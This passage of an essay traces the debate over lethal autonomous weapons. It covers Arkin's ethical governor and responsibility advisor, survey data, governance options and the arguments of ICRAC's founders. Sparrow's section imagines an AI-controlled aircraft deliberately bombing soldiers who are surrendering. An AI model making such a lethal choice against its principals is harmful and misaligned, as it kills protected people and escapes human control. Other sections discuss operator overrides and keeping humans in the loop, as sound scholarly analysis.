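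The obligations make the test stricter than the law, which allows a soldier to shoot an enemy fighter even when his orders do not require it. Arkin's robot may shoot only when its orders do require it. But when every condition holds, the robot must fire unless an operator steps in, whereas a soldier could still decide to let the man go.

To establish P, the program searched through weapons, aiming patterns and release positions for the combination most likely to destroy the target with the least harm to civilians. The prototype then looked up the result in a table with five levels of military importance and four levels of collateral damage. The table allowed no collateral damage for targets of the lowest importance, and even a high level for those of the highest. Arkin's team made up these values for the demonstration. In a real system, whoever filled in the table would be judging the proportionality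 of attacks they had not yet seen.

Ethical behavioural control would build the same limits into the software that proposes actions, so that it seldom proposed a forbidden shot. The governor would then be a second check.

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) described a prototype that used a computational model of guilt to change a robot's behaviour after something had gone wrong. The model produced guilt when the robot broke one of its constraints or a human criticised it, and the software then restrained the robot's actions. According to Moral Machines' *Guilty robots make it into NYT* (2009), Arkin had also considered remorse, compassion and shame, but chose guilt because it could condemn something specific.

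IEET's *Could Artificial Morals and Emotions Make Robots Safer?* objects that such software starts working only after the weapon has committed an atrocity. That is true, though the governor is meant to prevent the first atrocity and the adaptor might prevent a second. A more serious difficulty is that somebody has to notice the error. If the robot mistook a farmer for a fighter, its records would show a lawful killing, and the adaptor would have nothing to correct until a person discovered the mistake.

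The responsibility advisor is a program the operator has to go through before a mission. It explains what the robot must and must not attack, and records who accepted responsibility for sending it.

### A funeral in a cemetery

Arkin's team tested the software on a case from September 2006, when the US military found a group of Taliban fighters at a funeral and declined to bomb them. In the simulation, an autonomous aircraft finds the fighters in a cemetery.

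The operator enters their name, military identity number and date of last training, and a server checks these details. They choose a mission that a commander has already approved and read its obligations one at a time, with news reports of similar cases, ticking each obligation to accept it. The advisor then shows any prohibitions that have changed since the operator's training. Here the operator learns that the aircraft must fire on certain targets but not on those near cultural property. They type their name to accept responsibility, and the advisor passes the rules to the governor.

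In flight, the aircraft identifies the fighters and its control software proposes an attack. The governor records that the target is an identified enemy group, inside the area where the mission allows attacks, and close to a cultural landmark. Because being close to the landmark triggers a prohibition, the governor blocks the shot and reports the reason, and the aircraft continues its mission.

The software reached the same decision that people had reached in 2006, so the test showed that a program could follow a rule that soldiers had followed. People had done much of the legal work beforehand by deciding that a cemetery counts as cultural property, marking it on the map and setting a minimum distance from it.

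A human can also intervene during the mission. The governor gives or withholds permission to fire, and an operator's override reverses the result:

| Governor | Operator's override | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Do not fire | Off | Cannot fire |
| Do not fire | On | Can fire |
| Fire | Off | Can fire |
| Fire | On | Cannot fire |

A single operator could stop an attack without giving a reason, as with an emergency stop. To force an attack that the governor had blocked, two people, ideally the operator and an immediate superior, would have to enter authorisation codes. The system would then report the override to military lawyers and international authorities. Arkin and colleagues thought it might be wiser to leave that option out, so that the system could only err towards not firing.

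If a system followed the table literally, an override used to stop an attack could later permit one. Suppose an operator stops an attack and leaves the override on, and the target then moves next to a hospital. The governor now withholds permission too, and the override reverses that into permission to fire. A working system would have to clear the override, or require the two authorisations, at that moment.

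Arkin's operator is on the loop, able to stop the robot, as long as the radio link works. If the link fails, nobody can stop the robot, and the only human input is what people wrote and signed before take-off. Arkin asked in his book whether a human in the loop should confirm each attack or only set the mission. Under this design, setting the mission is enough.

The advisor was meant partly to answer Robert Sparrow's worry that nobody could fairly be blamed for a robot's war crime. It would make a responsible person easier to find, but a signature gives the operator no control over how the robot tells one person from another. Arkin and his colleagues conceded that it would be naive to expect the advisor to solve every problem of responsibility.

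They also thought the advisor might be used with tele-operated robots. Even with a human in direct control, the system could warn of a likely violation and require a second pull of the trigger. This would be slower than letting the robot decide, but it would keep a person in the loop and preserve much of the protection Arkin wanted, since a shot would need both a person's decision and the absence of a legal objection.

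### What worked, and what Arkin assumed

Arkin's final report to the army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), lists working prototypes of the governor, the advisor and the adaptor, but none of ethical behavioural control. The prototypes ran in MissionLab, his laboratory's software for planning and simulating robot missions. The advisor was only partially complete. In its feasibility test, an experimenter played an inexperienced user to see whether the advisor displayed the right obligations and prohibitions. Later experiments would have to test whether such advice made people obey the law more often.

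Schneier (2008), in *Ethics of Autonomous Military Robots*, quotes Arkin's description of the 2007 design as "very preliminary and subject to major revision". The D in the governor's test was a much larger gap, because the project assumed that robots would be able to identify targets accurately and know how certain they were. Arkin and colleagues admitted that robots could not yet do this in most situations, though they expected machines eventually to do it better than people. Noel Sharkey's main objection was that robots could not tell civilians from combatants and perhaps never would.

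If the robot was not certain enough, it was to hold its fire and look for more information. This helps when the robot registers its uncertainty, but not when it misidentifies someone with high confidence, because the governor would then correctly apply the law to a mistaken identification.

The case that troubled Arkin most involved the crew of an American Apache helicopter in Iraq, who fired on three men laying a roadside bomb, killing two and wounding the third. A superior ordered the pilot to kill the wounded man, and the pilot reluctantly obeyed. Arkin hoped that an autonomous system would recognise that the man was effectively a prisoner of war, refuse the order and explain why. His team included the case in the advisor's test, and the advisor gave the user correct information about the duties owed to prisoners. To save the man, though, a robot would also have had to detect from the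 air that he could no longer fight, which is harder than stating those duties.

So the prototypes supported the claim that a machine can apply some of the laws of war consistently if it has correctly identified what is in front of it. They did not test Arkin's hypothesis that machines would behave better than soldiers. That test would have needed real sensors, real surroundings and a comparison with human decisions.

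### What people thought of the idea

*Lethality and Autonomous Systems* (Moshkina and Arkin, 2007) reports a survey for the army project that asked soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public about Arkin's idea. Moshkina and Arkin recruited people through robotics conferences, newsgroups, magazine articles and emails to state legislators, and closed the online questionnaire in October 2007. Of the 517 respondents, 430 gave answers complete enough to use. Of these, 234 had experience in robotics research, 127 in the military and 69 in policymaking, with some overlap, and the remaining 116 counted as the general public.

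The questionnaire distinguished a human soldier, a robot acting as an extension of a soldier, and an autonomous robot. A person had direct authority over the robot acting as an extension, especially over its use of lethal force, while the autonomous robot could decide to use lethal force without direct human authorisation. Respondents said whether each was acceptable in six roles and in several kinds of warfare that involved taking human life. They were to assume that the robots followed the same laws of war as soldiers.

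| Percentage who agreed or strongly agreed | Soldier | Robot as extension | Autonomous robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average over all roles | 85 | 73 | 51 |
| Reconnaissance | 91 | 93 | 85 |
| Crowd control | 78 | 54 | 30 |
| Average over situations involving killing | 68 | 56 | 33 |

People accepted an autonomous robot as a scout almost as readily as they accepted a soldier, but only a third accepted one that killed. This is awkward for Arkin, because the question already assumed that the robot would obey the law. Even among roboticists, only 31 per cent accepted a robot that killed, compared with 44 per cent of those with military experience and 25 per cent of the general public.

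Two-thirds of respondents also thought robots should meet higher ethical standards than soldiers, and 59 per cent thought a robot should be able to refuse an unethical order. If an autonomous robot killed by mistake, 77 per cent would hold senior military authorities significantly responsible, 71 per cent the designer and 41 per cent the robot itself. While 53 per cent saw saving civilian lives as a significant benefit of using robots in war, 67 per cent saw the risk to civilian lives as a significant concern, and 69 per cent thought robots would make wars easier to start.

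These figures describe only the volunteers who answered, not the public. The typical respondent was an American or Western European man in his twenties or thirties who liked technology and robots, and only 11 per cent were women. Moshkina and Arkin therefore limited their statistical tests to the roboticists, the group they had reached most thoroughly. People who like robots are probably more willing than most to accept armed ones, so the recruitment method is unlikely to explain the opposition to autonomous killing. Many of those who abandoned the survey did so when the questions about acceptable roles began, which Moshkina and Arkin attributed to discomfort with the subject.

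### Wallach and Allen's middle view

Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen took a more cautious position in *Moral Machines* (2009). The book is about what their blog post *Autonomy and Accountability in Robot Wars* (2010) calls artificial moral agents. They were interested in machines generally, not only weapons. In an earlier article with Iva Smit, they had argued that machines able to work independently in many settings would need "ethical subroutines" to assess their options. Arkin's team quoted the passage and said that its own design was in the same spirit.

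The book distinguishes "operational morality", where designers and users settle the moral questions in advance, from "functional morality", where the machine itself can assess some of the morally important features of a situation. Arkin's governor is mostly operational, because people write all its prohibitions and obligations, but it must determine for itself whether they apply. On this view, a machine can become more sensitive to moral considerations without becoming a full moral agent, and that sensitivity does not settle whether anyone should arm it.

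Wallach and Allen were also less sure than Arkin that people could foresee what such machines would do. Marchant and colleagues cite Wallach and Allen's book on how hard the dangers are to predict, and give the example of a semi-autonomous anti-aircraft gun that accidentally killed several South African soldiers. Arkin had tried to limit this problem by using written rules that people could inspect and by preventing the robot from changing through learning during a mission. That makes the legal reasoning more predictable, but the robot still has to interpret what its sensors pick up in a place its designers have never seen.

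### Governing weapons that seemed certain to come

In 2011 Arkin and ten co-authors, including lawyers, philosophers and a retired brigadier general, asked how governments might control lethal autonomous robots. They wrote that such robots "will ultimately be deployed", then reviewed ways to govern them without recommending a particular one.

A treaty could restrict any or all of developing, acquiring, testing, deploying, transferring and using the weapons. The international ban on blinding lasers, for instance, prohibits their use and trade but not their development. That ban is a protocol to the 1980 Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which more than a hundred states had ratified. The eleven authors suggested that states might add rules on robots to that convention. They also warned that treaties bind only the states that join, that members can leave, and that terrorist groups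 are not parties.

In the short term they expected more from "soft law", meaning agreed norms that nobody can enforce in court. Governments could copy the Australia Group, in which officials from 41 countries coordinate export controls to keep materials out of chemical and biological weapons. Scientists could write a code of conduct, as geneticists did after their 1975 conference at Asilomar. Countries could also share technical information, agree to a limited moratorium, or sign a framework convention with few duties at first and add stricter ones later, as they did to protect the ozone layer.

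Soft law is quicker to agree and easier to change, but it is weakest when a country thinks breaking the rules would give it a military advantage. That temptation would be strong if autonomous robots are as militarily useful as the paper suggests. The paper also raises a problem with regulating the technology itself, because the same robot could carry cargo or a gun and its software would keep improving for civilian reasons.

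The authors were confident about deployment but did not rule out a ban. They counted anti-personnel mines among the devices already using lethal force without direct human supervision. Most countries had since agreed to give up these mines, though the United States, Russia, China and 34 others had not. They thought the wisdom of a treaty on robots was "far from clear", and described ICRAC as a small group whose campaign had not yet gained the necessary momentum. But they pointed out that the campaign against landmines had also come from outside government, and had succeeded.

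## The four founders of ICRAC and their reasons for keeping the decision human

Sharkey, Sparrow, Altmann and Asaro had read one another's papers before they founded ICRAC at Sheffield in September 2009, one of them taking part electronically. As Altmann, Asaro and colleagues recalled in *Armed military robots* (2013), they had "different as well as shared concerns". All four wanted a person to make the decision to kill. Sharkey thought machines could not make it lawfully, and Sparrow thought that handing it to them would leave nobody to blame. Altmann worried about wars between states, and his worry extended to weapons that a person steered and fired. Asaro came to believe that a machine could not have the authority to kill, however well it performed, so better robots might satisfy Sharkey but not him.

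### Sharkey: robots that cannot tell whom they are shooting

In August 2007, soon after the US Army sent its first armed ground robots to Iraq, Sharkey warned in the *Guardian* of a world in which robots would decide "who, where and when to kill". He described the machines as "not bright enough to be called stupid". He did not yet write about a decision loop. He thought Predator strikes carried the same ethical responsibilities as any other air strike because pilots still made the decision. For robots that would decide for themselves, he wanted international legislation and a code of ethics.

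Sharkey began writing about the loop as he worked through American military plans. In *Weapons of Indiscriminate Lethality* (2009), he wrote that plans were well under way to "take the human out of the loop". His evidence was partly that one soldier cannot steer several robots at once, a staffing problem that Singer also described. He used almost the same sentence in a book chapter, *Killing Made Easy*, under the heading "In, On, or Out of the Loop". In *Saying 'No!' to Lethal Autonomous Targeting* (2010), he described a three-stage plan in which people would first be in the loop, then on it, and finally out of it.

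Sharkey's source for the middle stage was the *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009–2047*, which the US Air Force issued in May 2009. He relied on its sentence "Increasingly humans will no longer be 'in the loop' but rather 'on the loop'", meaning that they would monitor how the aircraft carried out certain decisions. The Air Force expected that by 2047 computers could run through Boyd's cycle in millionths or billionths of a second, and that the four steps would shrink towards "perceive and act".

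When Sharkey quoted the sentence, he left out "Increasingly", which made a gradual trend sound like a settled outcome. He also left out the paragraphs after it, in which the Air Force said that political and military leaders had to resolve the legal and ethical questions before machines could be allowed to make lethal decisions. It wanted commanders to set the level of autonomy for each type of mission, and humans to be able to override the aircraft instantly. It also wanted the ethical discussion to happen soon, so that it would guide the technology rather than follow it, which is close to what Sharkey was asking for.

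He was right about the direction, though, since the same pages describe a potential path to "full autonomy". The plan is good evidence that the Air Force was preparing for such weapons, but not that it had decided to have them. The US Air Force's *RPA Vector* replaced the plan in February 2014.

Sharkey also had a low opinion of the middle stage. In *Automating warfare is ethically dangerous* (2011), he described the person on the loop as someone who sends in a swarm of robots and may be able to call it off, if the radio or satellite link is working. By then he had also become much more critical of remotely piloted drones. He thought an illusion of accuracy was encouraging their use where many civilians were dying.

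Sharkey's legal argument begins with the limits of robots' sensors. Cameras, infrared detectors, sonar and lasers could show that something was a human being, but not much more. Some laboratory systems recognised faces but did not work well on moving people. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare*, he pointed out that British teenagers beat surveillance cameras by wearing hooded jackets.

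Sharkey did not think better sensors would be enough, because a programmer can easily write "if civilian, do not shoot", but the computer also needs a test for "civilian". The 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions defines a civilian as anyone who does not belong to certain categories of fighter, and adds that a doubtful case counts as a civilian. Sharkey accepted that robots might do no worse than ordinary bombardment in a war between armies in clearly marked uniforms. But armies wanted them for fighting insurgents, and identifying an insurgent may require understanding what he intends. Sharkey gave the examples of children forced to carry empty rifles and of insurgents burying their dead. Arkin's software had handled a funeral correctly, but only because people had already marked the cemetery on its map.

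The rule about doubtful cases partly solves the problem. A robot that followed it strictly would hold its fire whenever it was unsure, as Arkin intended. But among insurgents it would be unsure most of the time, so an army would have little reason to buy it.

Proportionality was even harder for a robot to judge. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that an enemy commander is in a house with four civilians. A computer can do the multiplication, but somebody has to tell it how many civilian deaths the commander's death would justify, and the law gives no figure. Human officers have no figure either, and Sharkey conceded that they make such judgements almost daily and do so subjectively. He preferred their judgements to a robot's largely because a court can hold an officer to account. His argument from proportionality therefore depends on an argument about responsibility, which he took from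 Sparrow. He illustrated it with his washing machine, which would not care if he threatened to break its door off for leaving stains.

Some of Sharkey's own evidence also showed how badly people can decide. In one Predator strike with a human in the loop throughout, CIA operators mistook a man in Afghanistan for Osama bin Laden, according to a report by the journalist Seymour Hersh that Sharkey cited. Their missile killed three people, later reported to be local men looking for scrap metal.

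Arkin asked only that robots behave better than real soldiers, and he answered his critics by pointing to a survey by the US Army Surgeon General's office that had found disturbing attitudes and conduct among American troops in Iraq. By his standard, robots' mistakes don't settle the matter until they are compared with soldiers' mistakes. Sharkey also found the survey worrying, but he would have spent the money on training and monitoring the troops. He noted that a robot without anger would also lack sympathy and mercy.

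Arkin and Sharkey agreed that time would show whether robots could discriminate. Arkin expected them to be able to within twenty-five years, Sharkey thought this too optimistic, and they bet a pint of beer on it. Sharkey's objection is therefore strong against the machines of 2009 but uncertain as a reason for a permanent ban.

Two of his fellow founders came close to saying so. In *Uninhabited Systems and Arms Control*, a 2010 interview, Altmann conceded that if robots consistently performed better than humans, one could argue that the law of war would even require replacing the humans. He did not expect robots to reach that level for at least one or two decades. He mentioned RoboCup, a robot football competition whose organisers hoped to beat the human world champions by the middle of the century, as a guide to the pace of progress. He added that machines at or above the human level could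 bring dangers far beyond war, which might justify banning their development altogether.

In *Robots and respect* (2016), Sparrow went further and argued that the ethical case for autonomous targeting in restricted settings was stronger than critics had acknowledged. He still thought it unlikely that such weapons could be used ethically against insurgents or infantry in towns in the foreseeable future. He also objected to Arkin's standard itself, because it assumes that fewer wrongful deaths are enough to make a weapon acceptable. Someone who thinks certain ways of killing are wrong regardless of the number of wrongful deaths will reject that assumption.

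Sharkey had described one restricted setting himself. The BLU-108 is an American munition that parachutes towards the ground and releases four small warheads, which use infrared and laser sensors to find hot objects of a certain height, such as vehicles. They cannot distinguish a tank from a bus. Sharkey thought the weapon could still be lawful because a person decides where to drop it and it reaches only 820 feet in every direction. A mobile robot can go as far as its fuel or battery allows. If it were chasing a lorry that overtook a school bus, it might switch to the bus.

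This comparison makes Sharkey's position more moderate than the title *Saying 'No!'* suggests. If the problem is that a robot wanders beyond the area a human has judged, limiting its range and running time would solve much of it. He recognised that lawyers might treat a robot confined to a "kill box", a marked-off target area, like a bombing mission, and he said states should at the very least discuss such limits.

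He was less impressed by a proposal from J. S. Canning, a US Navy engineer, to "let men target men" and let machines target other machines. Like Singer, he objected that destroying a weapon usually means hitting whoever is using it. He imagined a robot killing a little girl who had pointed her ice cream at it, and he asked what would happen if an enemy put weapons on the roof of a school. These objections are good on land but have much less force at sea, where a ship's gun shoots at a missile that nobody is holding.

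### Sparrow: a war crime with nobody to blame

In *Killer Robots* (2007), an article that shares its title with Krishnan's later book, Sparrow imagined an aircraft controlled by advanced artificial intelligence. It bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and made clear that they want to surrender. The aircraft understands the situation and attacks for a reason, perhaps that guarding prisoners would be too burdensome, and not because of a malfunction or confusion about orders. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime, so Sparrow asked whom to try when the pilot is a machine.

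His argument has five premises:

1. It is ethical to use a weapon in war only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible if they warned the buyer that the machine might attack the wrong targets, or if it has learned from experience to make choices they could neither predict nor control.
3. The commanding officer is not responsible if the machine really chooses its own targets, because his orders then influence what it does without determining it.
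4. The machine is not responsible, because responsibility requires that punishment be possible, punishment requires suffering, and the machine cannot suffer.
5. There is nobody else.

It follows that using such a weapon is unethical. The argument is valid, so a critic has to reject one of the premises.

Sparrow based the first premise on respect for the enemy. He wrote that killing people without anyone accepting responsibility treats them "like vermin", and that their relatives are entitled to know who killed them and why. He also argued, on practical grounds, that nobody can prosecute war crimes without identifying a culprit. He accepted that any war will involve some accidents for which nobody is to blame, but he objected to weapons that typically leave nobody to blame. He thought anti-personnel mines were wrong partly for this reason.

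Sparrow argued that a machine could be independent enough to relieve the officer of responsibility yet unable to bear any itself. He explained this apparent inconsistency with the example of child soldiers. A child with a rifle makes real choices that his commander does not control, but he does not understand their moral meaning well enough to deserve punishment. Sparrow expected advanced robots to be in the same position for the foreseeable future.

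The example also suggests a reply he did not discuss. Most people would blame a commander who sends children into battle for what the children do there, and would blame him more because the children cannot be held responsible. If that is fair, it is hard to see why an officer who sends out an unpredictable robot should escape blame.

Sparrow considered a similar reply based on artillery. A shell may land in the wrong place, and the officer who ordered the shot is responsible because he accepted that risk. Sparrow agreed that this reasoning covers a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he thought it was a strange way to treat a weapon that armies advertise as smart and whose makers claim it selects targets. The better the machine is at choosing targets, the weaker the comparison with a stray shell.

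Armies could also appoint someone to take responsibility. Quillette's *In Defence of Combat Robots* (2018) grants that punishing an unfeeling robot is pointless, and assigns responsibility to whoever signs off on its configuration, to the commander of the unit, or to both. Arkin's responsibility advisor served the same purpose. Sparrow had anticipated this and thought it would be unfair, because an officer might go to prison for an act he did not control.

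How unfair it would be to punish the officer depends on what he is charged with. International criminal law already holds commanders responsible for crimes by their troops that they knew or should have known about and did not try to prevent. An officer who sends out a robot with a record of shooting prisoners is in much the same position. Sparrow's argument is convincing when the robot has a clean record and does something nobody could have foreseen, because the law would then have to punish the officer for bad luck or let the killing go unpunished.

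Thomas Hellström, whose paper Altmann and his co-founders published in 2013, rejected the premise that a machine cannot be held responsible. He proposed dividing responsibility between people and robots, and thought it might eventually make sense to punish a robot that learns from experience. Sparrow had argued that for a machine to be punished, its suffering would have to matter so much that punishing it when it was innocent would seriously wrong it. A robot that met this test would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a human would still put a person at risk.

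Sparrow's argument also covers fewer weapons than the paper's title suggests, because it concerns a kind of machine that nobody had built in 2007. He wrote that existing autonomous weapons were still comparable to other long-range weapons that may go astray, so the argument leaves out the Phalanx and the BLU-108. It hardly applies to Arkin's design either, since Arkin did not allow his robot to learn during a mission.

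Sparrow accepted that requiring a human to approve each use of lethal force would avoid the difficulty in the short to medium term. The manager of the army's Future Combat Systems programme had been quick to assure him that a human would give this approval. Sparrow did not expect this to last, for some of the reasons Singer later gave, such as the speed of combat and the weakness of radio links. He added that once one country could use weapons without human oversight, every other country would have a strong incentive to do the same.

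Sparrow also thought that having a person at the trigger did not guarantee that somebody was responsible. Researchers were developing cockpit displays in which a computer interprets the radar signals and shows the pilot icons for friend and foe. If an icon is wrong, the pilot who fires at it has made the last decision, but the mistake that mattered was in the computer's interpretation.

### Altmann: wars that nobody intended

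Altmann had worked on physics for disarmament for 25 years, including sensors for checking whether states keep to treaties. He shared Sharkey's concern about civilians and thought the requirements of distinction and proportionality were enough to rule out autonomous attack for the time being. But he considered reducing the risk of war at least as important, and he feared that armed robots would increase it. The United States had a near-monopoly on armed drones, and he expected other states to follow if it kept developing them. Sharkey counted 51 countries in 2011 that had bought military robots or had programmes to develop them, though the figure doesn't show how many of the robots were armed.

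Sparrow explained the danger in more detail in *Predators or Plowshares?* (2009). An aircraft without a crew can stay up for a very long time because its operators work in shifts on the ground. A state could therefore keep armed drones or uncrewed submarines permanently just outside a rival's territory. A drone circling 20 kilometres from the border at 800 kilometres an hour could reach it in 90 seconds, while the same aircraft would need two and a half hours from a base 2,000 kilometres away. The rival government would have only those 90 seconds to decide whether it was under attack, and may decide wrongly. Its own drones might also be following the first ones, ready to destroy them, so a collision or a misread manoeuvre could start the shooting.

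Drones pose this risk even when a crew steers them by satellite, since the warning time is just as short. Autonomy adds a further risk, because the machines would then decide whether to open fire in such an encounter, and a war might begin without any person having chosen it. Altmann thought such an accident might escalate to nuclear war.

Like Lawrence Korb, both men also feared that leaders would go to war more readily if few of their own soldiers were likely to die. This concern, too, applies to remotely controlled weapons. Sparrow gave much less weight to the familiar complaint that operators find it easier to kill from thousands of miles away. The crews of battleships and B-52 bombers had long killed people they never saw.

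The argument about stability rests on scenarios, and neither Altmann nor Sparrow could point to a war that drones had started by accident. Submarines and missiles had also cut warning times long before drones. Drones could arguably even improve stability, since a country that loses one has no dead pilot to avenge and may find it easier to let the matter drop. Quillette dismisses "arms race" as just a term for technological competition in weapons. That does not address the point about the 90 seconds, which concerns where the weapons are and how fast they can strike, but it is a fair challenge to anyone who treats an arms race as bad in itself.

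Because the problem is the weapons' reach, the remedies differ from Sharkey's and resemble older arms control. Sparrow would have started with limits on range and mission length. If states refused, he wanted them at least to keep armed drones a certain distance from one another's territory in peacetime, or to limit the destructive power that long-range ones could carry. Altmann also worried about existing treaties. The Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, for example, counted tanks and combat aircraft, but states might build armed robots outside its definitions or argue about which drones counted as aircraft. In *Arms control for armed uninhabited vehicles*, he proposed similar limits for other parts of the world if an outright ban proved impossible, along with prohibitions on very small armed vehicles.

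Checking such limits would be difficult. Two drones with the same engine, sensors and missiles can differ greatly in what their software allows them to do. Engineers can test that software in a simulation, where no inspector or satellite will see it, and install it later. University research on robot football or search and rescue also has military uses. According to British Pugwash's *Armed robots and military nanotechnology* (2010), Altmann told a meeting in London that an agreement would need intrusive monitoring that many states, including the United States, might resist. He thought the alternative might be growing instability. The limits that Sparrow put first have a practical advantage, because inspectors can measure range and weapons more easily than they can find out whether a person approved a particular shot.

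Altmann's minimum requirement was that a human decide on each use of a weapon. He wanted the law to require this explicitly because he expected military pressure for autonomy long before robots were good enough. He also thought a remotely controlled weapon that lost contact should have to destroy itself, so that it could not fight on alone.

Altmann did not assume that people would decide well. In September 2009 a NATO air strike near Kunduz in Afghanistan hit two stolen fuel trucks and the crowd around them. Altmann concluded from press accounts that the commanding officer had knowingly chosen to bomb the people as well, although the pilots had offered several times to fly low first and scare them away. He thought an armed drone would probably have made no difference.

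Altmann later returned to the subject with Frank Sauer, a German scholar of international relations, in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*.

### Asaro: an authority that people may not hand over

Asaro's first paper on the subject, *How Just Could a Robot War Be?* (2008), left open whether autonomous weapons should be banned. He tested them against just war theory, which covers when war is permissible and how to fight it, relying mainly on the American philosopher Michael Walzer's version. The theory assumes that people start and fight wars, so it gives no clear answer if a machine sets off a war that no government intended. It also allows soldiers to kill one another because each is a danger to the other, a justification that fits badly when one of the fighters has no life to lose. Asaro concluded that there were deep contradictions between the principles meant to govern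 war and people's intuitions about autonomous weapons, which gave reason to examine those principles.

In *On Banning Autonomous Weapon Systems*, published in the *International Review of the Red Cross* in 2012, Asaro argued that the law of war already implicitly requires human judgement. Distinction, proportionality and military necessity all require somebody to interpret a situation and weigh reasons, and the law addresses them to people. He also appealed to the human right not to be killed arbitrarily. In his view, a killing is arbitrary unless a person has considered whether it is justified. He concluded that nobody may delegate to an automated process the authority to start using lethal force.

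Suppose a computer predicted guilt more accurately than juries do. Many people would still object to letting it sentence a defendant to death, because they think he is owed a hearing before someone who can understand what he says and what it means to kill him. Asaro thought a person targeted in war was owed something similar, though war allows far less time for it. A soldier who presses a button just because a light has come on does not meet that obligation, so Asaro required more than a human in the loop. The soldier must also have the time and information to make a considered decision.

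Asaro's argument is the only one of the founders' that would rule out a machine with a perfect record. It would require him to choose soldiers over a robot even if the soldiers would kill twenty civilians and the robot ten. He can reply that no such robot exists, but then he is relying on Sharkey's argument rather than his own. Or he can say that the manner of a killing matters as well as the number of deaths. Many people believe this about executions and torture, but it is harder to say to the families of the ten additional civilians the soldiers would kill.

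In 2016 Sparrow defended a related argument, that autonomous weapons fail to respect the humanity of the enemy, but he acknowledged a different weakness. The strongest version of the argument requires thinking of the robot itself as the killer. If the robot is only the means by which an officer kills, the officer has delegated nothing, just as a gunner delegates nothing to a shell. What counts as disrespect then depends partly on convention. Sparrow thought this still supported a prohibition, because people regard some ways of treating the dead and the defeated as degrading, and those conventions matter.

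### Which arguments need a loop

Asaro's argument depends most on the idea of a loop, because he objects to the absence of a person at the moment of decision. Sharkey's depends on it only while robots cannot tell civilians from combatants, and even during that time he could accept a weapon that chose targets within a small area a human had already judged. Sparrow's argument about responsibility is about control. A pilot in the loop may not be to blame if he trusts a false icon on his screen, while an officer who fires an ordinary shell is responsible for where it lands even though he cannot call it back.

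Altmann's argument about stability, which Sparrow shared, does not depend on whether a human is in the decision loop. A treaty that only required a person to make a considered decision before each shot would satisfy Asaro and give Sharkey most of what he wanted, but it would still let a state keep a fleet of remotely piloted aircraft circling 90 seconds' flight from its neighbour's border.

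## ICRAC's Mission Statement of 2009 and Berlin Statement of 2010

The four founders of ICRAC issued their first joint text in September 2009, after a two-day meeting in Sheffield. The text had to accommodate the different remedies they wanted. Altmann and colleagues later recalled that American military roadmaps had included autonomous weapons since the early 2000s, but governments were not yet discussing the ethical and humanitarian problems with one another.

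Fleming (2009) reported ICRAC's founding in the *New Scientist* article *Campaign asks for international treaty to limit war robots*. The committee feared that armed forces would gradually give up the principle of a "man in the loop". It planned to recruit more members, monitor new weapons, write a report for the European Parliament and hold a conference in Germany. It sought preventive arms control, which means agreeing limits on a weapon before armies depend on it.

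Fleming also interviewed Michael Codner, head of military sciences at the Royal United Services Institute, a London defence think tank. Codner accepted that it would be difficult to keep the user responsible for a robot that made its own decisions, but he thought the problem was some way off, which left time to address it in ethics and law. He and ICRAC disagreed mainly about timing. Early limits are easier to accept because no state has to give up weapons it has already paid for. But negotiators then have to define a weapon that nobody has built, and the founders' first text did not attempt a definition.

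### Five points for discussion

In ICRAC's *Mission Statement* (2009), the founders call on the international community to start urgent talks about an arms control regime for military robots, and list five points they want those talks to consider.

The opening point is the danger that the robots could lower the threshold of armed conflict. It includes no proposed measure against this danger, and it covers remotely piloted weapons as well as autonomous ones.

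The statement next lists a prohibition on developing, deploying and using armed autonomous systems, and then the principle that "machines should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people". The prohibition is wider than the principle. It would seem to cover a Phalanx gun in automatic mode, which selects and attacks targets by itself, but the principle does not, because the gun shoots at missiles rather than people. The founders made no exception for such guns.

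The text's only mention of a loop is in the third point, which proposes limits on the range and weapons of "man in the loop" systems, and on deploying them in ways that threaten other states. American officials used the phrase to reassure people, but ICRAC's founders used it as a label for tele-operated weapons, which they also wanted to restrict. A Predator whose crew approves every shot has a human in the loop, but under this point a state might still have to keep it away from a rival's border. The point reflects a concern about warning times that Altmann and Sparrow shared.

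The fourth point would ban nuclear weapons on unmanned systems. Taken literally, it would cover every nuclear missile, since missiles have no crew. The founders can hardly have expected talks about robots to achieve that. The last point would prohibit robotic space weapons, which comes close to a general ban on weapons in space because any weapon in orbit would almost certainly be uncrewed.

These last two proposals were easy to make fun of. *Popular Science* headlined its report "No Nuke-Wielding Bots in Space" and mentioned *Battlestar Galactica* and *Terminator*. BotJunkie, a robotics blog, called the committee "Well Intentioned But Kinda Ridiculous". Sharkey replied, and BotJunkie's Evan Ackerman answered him. Sauer (2011), who collected the early coverage for ICRAC's website, recommended the exchange to readers, so the committee evidently did not mind them seeing the criticism.

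### The Berlin workshop and its vote

The promised conference, "Arms Control for Robots – Limiting Armed Tele-Operated and Autonomous Systems", took place in Berlin from 20 to 22 September 2010. ICRAC organised it with money from the German Foundation for Peace Research and the British Joseph Rowntree Charitable Trust. In an interview published by the Austrian Ministry of Defence (2010), Altmann had said that the important arms-producing states would have to agree on mutual limits and ways of checking them. ICRAC wanted to work out concrete proposals, and he hoped some states would then take the initiative.

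According to *Arms Control for Robots*, the project page of the German foundation Deutsche Stiftung Friedensforschung, the organisers planned to invite most of the scholars who had written about the ethics, law or security effects of unmanned vehicles, along with some people from military research and planning, the Red Cross, a few politicians or their staff, and a few campaigners. In *Robot warfare*, a *Guardian* article published four days before the workshop, Bowcott (2010) listed a similar mix of participants, including Red Cross representatives, military advisers, human-rights lawyers and peace activists.

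The participants drafted a longer statement together, and a majority voted to endorse it. According to the note that ICRAC published with the text, the participants disagreed about its details and about the underlying questions of ethics, policy and political strategy. Some could not vote or sign because of the institutions they worked for, so a missing signature does not prove disagreement. The note does not include a vote count.

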